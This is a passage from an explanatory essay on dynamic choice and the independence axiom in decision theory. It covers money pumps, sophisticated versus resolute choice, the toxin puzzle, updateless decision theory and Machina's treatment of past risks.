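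Buchak's defence explains why the agent dislikes the risk, but the news alone does not create that risk. The agent could still take the million after hearing that the ticket is low, and if it could commit itself to L1, it would have no reason to pay for silence. Siniscalchi analyses the refusal as a trade-off between information and commitment, since waiting for information leaves the choice to the agent's later preferences, while choosing without it fixes the choice in advance. If the agent could commit itself, the information could only help, because the agent would have every plan it has now and perhaps some better ones. So the agent would pay $9,900 to stay ignorant for the same purpose as it would pay $9,900 to have the swap cancelled, and anyone who finds one of these payments reasonable should probably accept the other.

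### Ties, and a comparison with incomplete preferences

So far the agent has always had a strict preference at the later choice point. If it is indifferent there, backward induction doesn't predict its choice. Suppose that after a low ticket the agent can choose between a sure million and a 71% chance of $5M, which it values equally. Before the draw, however, it values the plan to take the million at 1 and the plan to take the chance at 0.943. Under consistent planning, the agent breaks the tie in favour of its earlier preference, so it expects to take the million and the whole tree is worth 1.

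If the chance rises to 72%, the agent will prefer it to the million after a low ticket, so the tree is worth only about 0.946. Improving one of the agent's options has made it worse off by its initial standards, and it would pay over $54,000 to prevent the change. For an expected utility maximiser, improving a later option never lowers the value of the tree.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld based an argument for independence on ties of this kind in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988). Under his *substitution* principle, an acceptable plan should remain acceptable when we replace an option at a later choice point with another that the agent finds equally good there. The agent that squares probabilities violates this principle because, before the draw, it finds the plan to take the million acceptable but not the plan to take the 71% chance.

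Other violations of independence lead to the same result. If an agent prefers X to Y but YpC to XpC, we can make X gradually worse until the agent is indifferent between it and Y after the chance event. Before the chance event, the agent still prefers YpC to the mixture with the worsened X, since it preferred YpC even to the mixture with the original X. Foresight does not help, because the agent has made no mistake about what it will do.

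Seidenfeld used this to compare two ways of departing from expected utility theory. One gives up independence but keeps *ordering*, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Isaac Levi proposed the other, which gives up ordering but keeps independence. Levi's agent can be undecided between several weightings of its options, each of which obeys expected utility theory, and it may choose any option that is best on at least one of them. Each weighting ranks the plans at the start the same way it ranks the options later. Two options can both be permissible without being equally good, so there is no tie that would justify substituting one for the other. According to the journal's *Editors' Note* on the debate, Seidenfeld claimed that abandoning independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequential choice that Levi's proposal avoids. Among the commentators, McClennen preferred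 to give up independence, and Hammond opposed giving up either.

McClennen objected that substitution begs the question. Someone who rejects independence holds that an option's value depends on what else might have happened. On that view, two options can be equally good after the draw but unequal as parts of a plan. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, calls this a natural complaint and describes Seidenfeld's attempt to answer it with a separate proof of substitution. He and Seidenfeld then argued about that proof for several years.

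Much of their dispute concerned what it means for a tie to persist. The usual test for indifference is to add a small bonus to one option and see whether the agent then takes it. Before the draw, the agent that squares probabilities cares a great deal which option gets the bonus. A dollar added to the million is worth a dollar, but a dollar added to the $5M prize makes the agent take the chance, which lowers the value of the tree by almost 0.06. Seidenfeld argued that a sophisticated agent of this kind cannot keep the same indifference at every choice point. His opponents could accept this and deny that it is a defect, since they never claimed that indifference would be stable.

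The comparison with Levi's proposal is also less one-sided than it seems, because Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump too. The woman who cannot compare law with music may swap law with the extra $1,000 a year for music, and then swap music for law without the extra money, which leaves her worse off than she began. But she could have refused either trade, whereas paying is the only acceptable choice for the sophisticated agent that violates independence, given its preferences and predictions. In that respect Seidenfeld's ranking of the two proposals seems right, even if his principle of substitution assumes too much. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* uses Seidenfeld's argument in a similar way. It first develops a sure-loss argument for the axioms of expected utility theory, and then turns to Seidenfeld's argument for readers who attach no importance to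 sure losses.

### Axioms for consistent planning

Economists usually describe consistent planning as a game between the successive selves of one person, in which each self anticipates the moves of the next. Siniscalchi objects that this does not explain what it means for a single person to adopt the strategy, and that nobody can observe a person's beliefs about her own future choices. He therefore characterises consistent planning by what the person prefers at each point when she compares whole decision trees. Three axioms do most of the work:

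- Sophistication: removing options from a later choice point makes no difference to the value of the tree, if the agent would then strictly prefer each of the remaining options to each of those removed.
- Weak commitment: if the agent will be indifferent between all the options at each of the next choice points, it values the tree as if it could already commit itself to any of them.
- Strategic rationality: at the present choice point, adding options that are no better than those already there makes no difference.

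Suppose an agent will choose between A and B if it draws a low ticket, and every other ticket pays a million. The agent values the tree that offers only A at 1 and the tree that offers only B at 0.9901. By the sophistication axiom, it must value the tree that offers both at 0.9901. Someone who watches it choose between trees can then infer that it expects to take B, even though it now prefers the tree that offers only A.

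Siniscalchi considers an agent whose preferences over plans are complete and transitive at each choice point. He proves that the agent satisfies the three axioms, and ranks all trees completely and transitively, if and only if it is indifferent between every tree and the plan that consistent planning selects from it. The theorem does not assume reduction, and it allows any attitude to risk. He also shows how to recover the agent's later preferences from its initial ones. To find out how much it will value B after a low ticket, we add a sure sum as an option at that choice point and vary its size. The agent initially values the tree as if the sum were not there, until the sum is large enough that it would later choose it over B, and from then on it values the tree as if B were not there. For the agent that squares probabilities, this change happens when the sum has a utility of about 1.65.

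Siniscalchi leaves ties out of the sophistication axiom for a reason that bears on Seidenfeld's argument. A stronger version would require that when the agent will be indifferent between two options, removing either makes no difference. In the tree where the million and the 71% chance are tied, the plan to take the million would then have to be as good as the plan to take the chance. Siniscalchi shows that in nearly all the familiar alternatives to expected utility theory, this small change brings back a version of Savage's P2, and so rules out the preferences that consistent planning was supposed to accommodate. The weak commitment axiom instead lets the earlier preference decide ties.

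These results make consistent planning a precise and testable theory of behaviour, without the need to think of a person as several selves. But an agent that satisfies all three axioms still prefers a tree with A alone to the same tree with B added, and will pay just as much at the start to get it.

### One agent, two points of view

Is there anything wrong with the agent that pays $9,000 to have the swap cancelled? Its choice at the start looks right. It compares $991,000 for certain with L2, which is what it would really get by not paying, and it prefers the former. But consider the three possible courses of action from both of its points of view:

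| Course of action | Value before the draw | Value after a low ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay $9,000 and keep the rest | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Pay nothing and decline the swap | 1 | 1 |
| Pay nothing and accept the swap | 0.9901 | About 1.65 |

Both before and after the draw, the agent ranks the second course above the first. It ends up with the first because, if it doesn't pay, it will take the third. Game theorists know this pattern from loans without a contract. Lender and borrower would both gain from a loan that the borrower repays, but once he has the money he prefers to keep it, so the lender doesn't lend.

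Several philosophers, including Sobel, Seidenfeld and Buchak, have pointed out that the second course is not available at the start, because the agent cannot make its later self decline. On this view, the agent has not passed up anything it could have had. Gustafsson, following Katie Steele, replies that the argument is directed at the agent's preferences, not its first choice. Only the agent's own later preferences prevent it from securing the free million.

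Brian Hedden has defended such agents by comparing them with the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose rationally but end up with a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson answers that the players get into difficulty because they want different things, whereas the agent in his money pumps has the same preferences throughout. This is convincing for the professor, who ranks the three contracts in the same way in every meeting with the dean, but less convincing for the agent that squares probabilities. That agent's earlier and later selves disagree about what to do, because its single rule makes it want to decline the swap before the draw and accept it after a low ticket.

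On the other hand, the agent's earlier and later selves share one bank account. Whichever ticket the agent ends up with, it has $9,000 less than it could have had. A lender who refuses a loan at least protects herself from a borrower who would gain at her expense. It is much harder to say whom the agent is protecting, since its later self would be the same person and would be glad of the swap.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested a rule, *self-regulation*, that might prevent such payments. An agent following it avoids, where it can, any move that may lead to a result it would not have picked if choosing among all the available plans at once. The rule lets the professor turn down the dean's first demand, although Gustafsson thinks that the reasoning behind backward induction still counts against him. The rule doesn't help the agent that squares probabilities. That agent would pick the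 free million if choosing among all the plans at once, but paying and not paying both lead to something else, so the rule favors neither.

Adopting expected utility theory would end the payments, but whether the agent would gain by its own initial standards depends on its utilities. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, it would accept the swap and end up with L2, which it currently values at slightly less than the $991,000 it has after paying. With the much more cautious utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05, it would keep the million and pay nothing. The sure loss therefore shows that the agent could have done better with other preferences, but not that either its earlier preference for the million or its later preference for the draw is mistaken. To keep both preferences and its $9,000, the agent has to be able to turn down the draw even when it prefers it.

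## Resolute choice: keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can turn down an option it prefers because it decided earlier to do so. He introduced this idea in 1985, called it *resolute choice*, and developed it in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent considers the whole decision tree at the start and adopts the plan it likes best. It then carries out the plan, even at points where it would have chosen differently without one.

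Sophisticated and resolute agents both do what they planned. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, dynamic consistency requires the plan and the later choice to agree, but does not specify which must be adjusted to match the other. A sophisticated agent chooses a plan that fits the choices it expects to make later, while a resolute agent makes its later choices fit its plan and so gives up separability.

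### Refusing the swap

In the earlier example, the agent that squares probabilities owns a sure million and can pay $9,000 before the draw to cancel the later offer of B. The plan it likes best is to pay nothing and decline the swap. A resolute agent adopts this plan. If the ticket is low, it declines the swap and keeps the million, even though it then prefers B.

| Way of choosing | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
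| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | $0 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sophisticated | $991,000 | $991,000 | $991,000 |
| Resolute | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

On every ticket, the resolute agent has $9,000 more than the sophisticated one. The resolute agent does not do better than the naive agent on every ticket, since the naive agent accepts the swap and usually wins $5M after a low ticket. The naive agent's only problem in this tree is that it ends up with the result it had ranked last.

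A resolute agent that knows all the offers in advance never suffers a sure loss. If one available plan pays less than another in every state, any reasonable rule, including the one that squares probabilities, ranks it lower, so the agent rejects that plan at the start and keeps to a better one. The trader who sells L1 for $5,000 and later offers B for another $5,000 makes only the first sale, and the agent keeps $995,000 on every ticket. The agent also has no reason to pay to avoid hearing whether the ticket is low, because the news won't make it abandon its plan.

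The pump with the coin toss also fails against a resolute agent. The agent's best plan is to pay $5,000 for L1 on heads and refuse to pay for L4 on tails. It values this plan at about 0.3065, compared with 0.305 for refusing everything. If the coin lands tails, the agent would rather buy L4, but it keeps L3 as planned.

### McClennen's pragmatic argument

McClennen used results like these to defend violations of independence. In Lotito's account, he takes from Hume the idea that a rational person chooses means sufficient to his ends. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

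1. A principle is a requirement of rationality only if an agent that violates it serves its own ends less well than it could have in the same circumstances.
2. Agents that violate independence sometimes serve their ends less well if they choose naively or sophisticatedly.
3. They never do so if they choose resolutely.
4. Resolute agents violate separability, so separability is not a requirement of rationality.
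5. Without separability, the derivation of independence from consistent choice fails, and so does the case for calling these agents irrational.

The argument is more or less valid, but its third premise is true only if we measure the agent's ends by its preferences at the start. The resolute agent gets the best available result by those preferences, but by its preferences after a low ticket, it takes something worth 1 and leaves something worth 1.65. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom*, the 2026 forum post that defends resolute choice, objects that an agent that violates separability gives up money it could have had, which is what was supposed to be bad about being money-pumped. McClennen needs to explain why the earlier preferences should count for more, or why doing worse by the later ones is no objection.

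McClennen looked for a reason to keep to the plan in cooperation among the agent's successive selves, each with its own preferences. Under his principle of *intrapersonal optimality*, resolute choice is justified when failing to be resolute would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. The tree with the fee meets this condition, because both selves prefer a full million to the $991,000 they get if the earlier self cannot rely on the later one.

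Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, gives an example without lotteries. Irene wants to diet but knows that she will give up, so she is inclined to have her dentist wire her jaw shut. She values the three results differently at the two times:

| | Stick to the diet | Have her jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
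| Irene when she is hungry | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Sticking to the diet is better than the wiring at both times. When she is hungry, Irene can see that the diet spares her something worse, and Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may be enough to keep her on it.

But by the time Irene is hungry, nobody is threatening to wire her jaw. She can stick to the diet, which she values at 3, or abandon it, which she values at 5. Gratitude might hold her back, but then she cares about something that the figures in the table leave out. The agent with the low ticket is in the same position, since it can no longer pay the fee and is choosing between the million and B.

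The cooperative argument also doesn't cover every case. Suppose nobody ever offers to cancel the swap. The sophisticated agent then accepts the swap after a low ticket. Its earlier self would have preferred the million, by 0.0099, but declining the swap would leave its later self about 0.65 worse off and give it nothing in return, so intrapersonal optimality doesn't support declining. The agent would thus have a cooperative reason to turn down B if someone had once offered to cancel the swap for $9,000, but not otherwise, and it is strange for its choice to depend on that. To say that the agent should obtain L1 in both cases, McClennen has to rely on the authority of the plan rather than the gains from cooperation.

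Cooperation may not pick out a single plan. Lotito extends resolute choice to a game in which two players take turns, and finds preferences for which both players would prefer either of two outcomes to the one backward induction leads to. If the players disagree about which of the two is better, they have to bargain. The same can happen between the selves of one agent whose tastes alternate. McClennen's rule lets the first self decide, but the later self could reasonably ask why a cooperative arrangement should always favor the first.

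### What keeping to a plan might mean

We have not yet said what the resolute agent wants when it declines the swap. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts and rejects them all. One builds the history of the choice into the outcomes, but this amounts to counting past risks, which is a different remedy. The other five take the outcomes as they are.

Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. Once it has resolved to keep the million, it wants the million more than B, even after a low ticket, so it declines the trade. Gustafsson answers that this concedes the point, because money-pump arguments are supposed to show that certain preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone actually goes broke. If an agent has to change its preferences to keep its money, there was apparently something wrong with its original preferences.

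The agent keeps its Allais preferences, though, since it still prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. It gives up only its preference for B over A after a low ticket, and only in trees where it had planned to take A. Offered A or B with no earlier plan, it still takes B. So the revision doesn't turn it into an expected utility maximiser, and a defender of the Allais preferences can say that the mistake lay in valuing the options afresh. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the agent has conceded everything, although it has still given up one of its original preferences.

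Gustafsson has another argument against this account, which is harder to answer. If adopting a plan changes what the agent wants, then adopting it is an additional option at the start, and we should draw it in the tree. This option may also take effort. Suppose the agent would pay up to $9,500 to avoid the effort of changing its preferences. It would then rather pay the $9,000 to have the swap cancelled, so it again takes a sure loss. An agent that never needs to change its preferences doesn't have to make this effort.

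Someone might say instead that a resolute agent is *unable* to depart from its plan once it has adopted it. Gustafsson thinks this gets ability wrong. A man who has decided to refuse a second drink can still say yes, even if we know that he won't. And if deciding did remove the later option, it would work like a rope or a contract, and the original tree contains neither. Some people may be unable to break a resolution because of their character, without adding a move to the tree, but then the advice to be resolute is useful only to people who already are.

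McClennen once appealed to preferences about preferences. On this account, the agent still prefers B after a low ticket, but it also has a *second-order* preference for being steadfast, which determines what it does. This fits some familiar cases, such as a smoker who wants a cigarette and wants not to give in to that want. Gustafsson objects that the axioms of expected utility theory concern the agent's overall preferences. If the wish to be steadfast is strong enough to decide what the agent does, then the agent prefers overall to decline. We might as well say that it cares about keeping to its plan, and describe its options accordingly.

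On the remaining and most literal account, the agent prefers B to the million, all things considered, but takes the million anyway. Gustafsson considers this plainly irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already cover everything the agent cares about, so the plan provides no further reason to take the million. To defend resolute choice in this form, one has to explain how an act can be rational when the agent prefers another available act. Philosophers have discussed that question mostly in relation to intentions, often using the toxin puzzle.

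### The toxin puzzle

In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account by morning if you had the intention at midnight.

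You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But the money depends only on adopting the plan to drink, so by tomorrow afternoon you will either have it already or have missed it, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this now, so you expect not to drink, which makes it hard to intend to. The agent that squares probabilities is in a similar position after a low ticket. It has already saved the $9,000, and declining B no longer earns it anything.

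David Gauthier held that it can be rational to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes him as saying that one's life may go better if one can commit oneself to an act that will not be the best one when the time comes. In such cases, Gauthier thought, it is rational to make the commitment and then to consider only acts compatible with it. Mintoff classes this as a commitment account, on which certain intentions, together with beliefs about how to fulfil them, are complete reasons for acting, without the support of any desire.

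Gauthier defended keeping to a useful intention only when carrying it out leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The drinker meets this condition because he gets a million dollars and a day of illness instead of neither. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier used a similar comparison to distinguish assurances from threats. If you assure a neighbour that you will help with his harvest after he has helped with yours, keeping your word leaves you better off than no agreement would have. If you threaten someone and he ignores you, carrying out the threat leaves you worse off than if you had kept quiet, so you have no reason to do it.

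Whether the agent with the low ticket passes depends on what we compare. If it would otherwise have paid the fee, it passes, since a million is more than $991,000. If nobody offered to cancel the swap, without the plan it would now be taking B, which it prefers, and its resolution looks more like a failed threat. In that case it passes only if we compare the million it holds with L2, the prospect it would have faced at the start. Gauthier's defence therefore has some of the same limits as the argument from cooperation. The two are alike because Gauthier had first applied the idea to dealings between people. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, takes up Gauthier's conclusion that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even where another choice would bring more utility.

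Michael Bratman objected to Gauthier's test. He agrees that plans are useful only if they are fairly stable, since nobody has time to reconsider everything. But when the afternoon comes, he argues, you can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan. You can only drink or not drink, and you prefer not to. Gustafsson relies on this objection when he rejects the literal account of resoluteness.

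Bratman proposed his own condition in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998). Roughly, you should keep to a plan despite a contrary preference if you would later be glad that you had, and would regret giving in. A pianist who has planned to drink only one glass of wine before a performance should refuse a second, because he would regret drinking it by the end of the evening. The toxin case doesn't meet the condition, because nobody would regret not drinking the toxin. The agent with the low ticket doesn't clearly meet it either, because if it accepts B, it has a ten in eleven chance of finishing with $5M and no regrets.

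In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand inclinations they expect to have later. He defends keeping to them by arguing that it can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering. A person who follows this habit doesn't weigh the options again and then act against the result, so they can keep to a plan without ever judging that something else would be better. This is probably the best answer to the charge that resolute agents choose against their preferences. It suits cases of temptation, where reconsidering is likely to produce a distorted judgement. But it doesn't help the agent that squares probabilities, whose judgement isn't distorted after the draw. That agent applies the same rule as before and knew in advance what the result would be.

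Derek Parfit objects to the strategy of inferring that an act is rational from the fact that it was rational to become disposed to do it. He argues in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier, that this inference sometimes fails. His best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber can't get anything out of him with threats. Taking the drug was sensible, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, it may be good to be an agent that declines the swap even if declining isn't rational. A follower of Gauthier can answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating at all, while the resolute agent understands what it is doing and why it planned to do it. This answer has some appeal in the toxin case, though probably less when it is time to drink the toxin.

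### Rabinowicz's wise choice

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested a less demanding rule, under which an agent follows its plan unless it *prefers* to deviate. Gustafsson calls this the conservative approach. Because it never requires anyone to act against a preference, it can't help the agent that squares probabilities, which strictly prefers B after a low ticket.

Keeping to the plan does help where the later options are tied or incomparable. The woman who cannot compare law with music gives up law with an extra $1,000 a year for music, intending to stay in music. When someone then offers her law without the money, she doesn't prefer it, so she keeps to her plan and avoids ending up worse off than she started. Gustafsson asks what would be irrational about her switching. She had rejected the plan that ends in law without the money because law with the money was available, and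 it no longer is. Rabinowicz may not need to say that switching would be irrational. As Gustafsson notes, Rabinowicz stresses that the agent can reasonably expect to follow its plan in such cases. The woman can therefore rely on that expectation when she plans, but it doesn't show that people who do switch have made a mistake.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, argues that agents that violate independence can combine foresight and resoluteness, which most writers treat as rivals. He calls the combination *wise choice*. A wise agent uses backward induction, as a sophisticated one does, but according to Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, it predicts its later choices from what it now prefers on the supposition that it will be in the later situation. That supposition can include its earlier moves and the plan it has adopted.

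Before the draw, the agent that squares probabilities asks what it would want if it had resolved to keep the million and then drawn a low ticket. If it would want the million, it can count on declining the swap and doesn't need to pay the $9,000 fee. If it would want B, it foresees that it will accept the swap, so it pays the fee as a sophisticated agent would.

Wise choice thus rejects separability, since a later choice may depend on an earlier plan. It also rejects resolute choice's assumption that the best plan in the abstract is the right one however the choices are spread over time. On Rabinowicz's view, a plan is worth adopting only if the agent can expect to be motivated by it. This makes wise choice more believable than McClennen's proposal but less protective, since it doesn't help an agent whose preferences don't respond to its plans.

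### Jaffray's compromise

Resolute choice also has a practical drawback. The agent has to compare every plan to find its favourite, and a tree with twenty yes-or-no choice points can contain more than a million plans. Backward induction is much quicker because it deals with one choice point at a time, but it assumes separability. Etchart (2002) proposes judging alternatives to expected utility partly by whether people could follow them and whether anyone could compute them. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, tries to meet both criteria.

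Jaffray points out that letting the first self dictate is only one way for the selves to cooperate. They have some interests in common and can't hide their intentions from one another, so other agreements are possible. He gives them the goal of avoiding *dominated* plans. A plan is dominated if some other available plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

At a minimum, each self can promise never to make a move that belongs only to dominated plans. The selves then use backward induction on the remaining moves. Jaffray calls this *justifiable choice*. In the tree with the swap, it rules out paying the $9,000, because declining the swap for free is better on every ticket. It doesn't rule out accepting the swap, so the later self accepts and the agent ends up with L2. The earlier self values this only 0.0009 less than paying the fee, and the agent avoids the sure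 loss.

Jaffray proves that justifiable choice always protects an agent from paying a fee only to return to an earlier position, and from paying to avoid information. But it doesn't always prevent the agent from following a dominated plan. Jaffray constructs a tree in which several moves each belong to some undominated plan but together make up a dominated one.

His fuller procedure closes this gap:

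1. Give each state a positive weight and find the plan with the highest weighted average gain. Ordinary backward induction can do this. The plan is undominated, because a plan that dominated it would have a higher average.
2. Repeat this with other weights to get a short list of undominated plans.
3. Starting from the last choice points, let each self pick the continuation it likes best, but only among continuations that fit together into a plan on the list.
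4. Work back to the start, where the first self picks from what remains.

The procedure always ends with an undominated plan, and each self's real preferences have some influence on which one. But a later self may have to sacrifice a great deal, and Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect unlimited goodwill. He therefore lets each self refuse any continuation that would leave it worse off, by more than some amount ε, than the best one it could enforce. In the swap tree, the later self has to give up about 0.65 for the agent to obtain L1. If ε is at least that large, the agent declines the swap; otherwise, the first self has to settle for L2. In some trees, every plan on the list is unacceptable to at least one self, and cooperation fails.

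This version is appealing because it treats resoluteness as a matter of degree. Most people can probably pass up a slightly better offer to keep to an earlier decision, but few would pass up a much better one. Jaffray assumes that the selves are willing to cooperate to some extent and works out what they can achieve. He doesn't try to show that a self which gives up ε is acting rationally.

### Choosing a policy before learning anything

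Writers on the forum LessWrong developed an idea similar to resolute choice through different reasoning. The forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* introduces the theory as a way to deal with dynamic inconsistency. An *updateless* agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. It judges policies by the probabilities it has before it observes anything, and uses later observations only to determine which part of the policy to carry out.

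In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gets you nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway, because a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, compared with nothing for refusing.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, agents of this kind violate independence, and their stability counts against the axiom. The post draws on a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that, once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. If an agent still cares about those worlds, what it does after tails can depend on what would have happened after heads.

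One reader objected that this mixes up actions and policies. An agent that pays the $100 makes an odd choice when that choice is viewed alone, but it may still be maximising expected utility over policies, in which case its preferences among policies satisfy independence. The post's author granted that this was possible, but said he was criticising the way economists and financial advisers apply the axiom to individual choices.

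The Allais trees show that an agent that fixes its policy in advance can either satisfy or violate independence. Suppose an updateless agent squares probabilities. If tickets 12–100 pay a million, it chooses the policy of taking A, and if they pay nothing, it chooses the policy of taking B. These policies have the same probabilities as L1 and L4, so its preferences among policies violate independence too. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, takes B in both trees and satisfies the axiom. But being updateless removes one reason to satisfy it. An agent that chooses a single policy once and for all makes no later choice that could conflict with the first, so the derivation of independence from consistent choice over time does not apply to it. This supports the claim, restated in the sequel *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, that rejecting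 independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent.

In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma that the resolute agent either acts against its present preferences or has changed them and no longer defends the old ones. The author answered that an agent may care about its whole trajectory from the beginning, in which case it wants the same thing at every choice point and does neither. His example was an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Another reader doubted that this example violates independence at all, since someone who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth seems to make the same choices, and the two did not settle the matter. The author's answer is coherent but doesn't quite address the dilemma, because an agent like that never comes to prefer B after a low ticket and so doesn't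 need resolve.

A different reader disliked resolute choice because it gives special importance to the time at which the agent fixes its strategy. In an invented tree, that time is the first choice point. People can seldom survey all their decisions before the first one comes up, and when they start planning can make a large difference. The agent that squares probabilities keeps the million after a low ticket if it plans before the draw, but if it starts planning only after seeing the ticket, its best plan is to take B.

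## Counting past risks and valuing stages separately

An agent needs resolve only if it comes to want something it had planned to turn down. The agent that squares probabilities comes to want B because, once it knows the ticket is low, it values A and B as if no other ticket had been possible. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that people who reject independence have no reason to ignore the tickets that weren't drawn. If the agent keeps those tickets in its calculation, it still prefers A after the draw and has nothing to resist. Other economists keep the later preference for B and change how the agent values its plans before the draw, so that it favours B from the start.

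### Chances the agent has missed

Let V be the agent's value for one-stage lotteries. Suppose it had a probability q of reaching a certain choice point, and would otherwise have received the lottery R. On Machina's proposal, once it gets there it values an option X at

V(XqR),

which is what the plan "take X if I get that far" was worth at the start. The agent knows that R is lost, but it still gives R a weight of 1 − q when it compares its options. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, write the idea as a formula for players in a game: switching to another move now is worth exactly as much as having planned that move originally.

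In the running example, q is 0.11 and R is a sure million. After drawing a low ticket, the agent values A at V(L1) = 1 and B at V(L2) = 0.9901, so it takes A as planned. If tickets 12–100 pay nothing instead, it values A at 0.0121 and B at 0.02, so it takes B, again as planned. The later ranking always matches the earlier one, so the agent is dynamically consistent whatever its rule for valuing lotteries.

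The agent therefore ends up with the same money as McClennen's resolute agent, but without choosing against a preference. It still buys L1 from the trader, but when he offers B after a low ticket, it compares 0.995 with about 0.985 and refuses. It also has no reason to pay to cancel a free swap that it correctly expects to decline.

Machina defends the agent's rejection of separability by arguing that a risk it has borne still matters to its later choices. Gul and Lantto quote his remark that such an agent feels the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than in the sense of being irrelevant. Similarly, we expect a person who has just eaten a pizza to take that into account when choosing her next meal.

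### The mother's coin

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. In Etchart-Vincent's version (*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, 2002), Benjamin then asks for another toss, and his mother answers that he has already had his chance.

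If she valued her options afresh, she would have to agree with Benjamin, since she still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. The same would be true after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. Machina's formula explains her refusal by still counting the half chance that Benjamin had of winning, so that giving Abigail the treat completes an even lottery. A rule of tossing again after heads would have given Benjamin a three-in-four chance.

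Her preferences conflict with expected utility theory, because a weighted average of two equal numbers can't be higher than both. If she slightly favoured Abigail and still preferred the toss, she would violate even the weak version of independence. Yet she seems reasonable, and her behaviour depends on a branch of the tree she can no longer reach.

Gustafsson offers a rival diagnosis, which the philosopher James Joyce had given in much the same form in 1999. The mother wants to be fair, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one, and the mother prefers the first. Once the coin has landed heads, she can bring about the fair outcome by giving Abigail the treat, and another toss would add nothing. On this description she satisfies independence, and she can ignore the missed branch because everything she cares about in it is already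 part of the outcome.

This seems the better account of the mother. Her reason would presumably be fairness, which has nothing to do with risk as such. Gul and Lantto also set the example aside because it concerns equity in allocating an indivisible prize. The agent with the low ticket isn't sharing anything, so the mother's example gives that agent little support.

### How finely to describe outcomes

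If outcomes can include fairness, however, it is hard to say what they can't include. The professor who pays the dean for his own contract could say that his preferences aren't cyclic. He prefers being an assistant professor when he could have been a full professor to being a full professor when he could have been an assistant professor, and similarly for the other two pairs. Each job then counts as a different outcome depending on the alternative, so there are six outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them contain no cycle. Anyone can escape any charge of violating transitivity in this way.

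The same move works for the Allais lotteries. Give ordinary "nothing" a utility of 0, and let x be the utility of "nothing, after turning down a sure million", which is what ticket 1 pays in L2. With utilities of 1 and 2 for the two prizes, an expected utility maximiser prefers L1 to L2 if

1 > 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01·x,

which holds whenever x is below −9. It still prefers L4 to L3, by 0.20 to 0.11. If $5M has a utility of only 1.2, any x below −1 is enough. So either independence permits the Allais preferences after all, or we need a rule about which differences between outcomes count.

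In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Without some limit on what people can rationally care about, he argued, the requirements of rationality would not constrain their preferences. The drawback of his rule is that decision theory can no longer deal only with the structure of someone's preferences. We have to decide what is worth caring about before we can say whether anyone has violated an axiom, and people who disagree about the Allais lotteries may also disagree about what is worth caring about.

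Still, the rule gives plausible answers. It lets the mother distinguish a fair result from an unfair one, and it stops the professor from inventing six outcomes unless he can explain why the rejected alternative should matter. Someone who would torment himself for years over a lost million can count the torment as part of the outcome, in which case his Allais choices may well maximise expected utility.

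A reason of this kind is much harder to find for the agent with the low ticket. Choosing B at that point means turning down a sure million, whatever tickets 12–100 would have paid. Any regret over ending up with nothing would be the same in both trees, so it can't explain why the agent should take A in one tree and B in the other. The agent would have to care about the prizes on the other tickets for their own sake, although nobody drew those tickets and what they would have paid now makes no difference to anyone.

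### Caring about the plan itself

An agent could also count whether it kept to its plan as part of each outcome. After a low ticket, it would choose between "the million, as planned" and "B, against the plan". Since it values B on its own at about $1.65 million, it would keep to the plan only if it minded breaking it about as much as losing $650,000.

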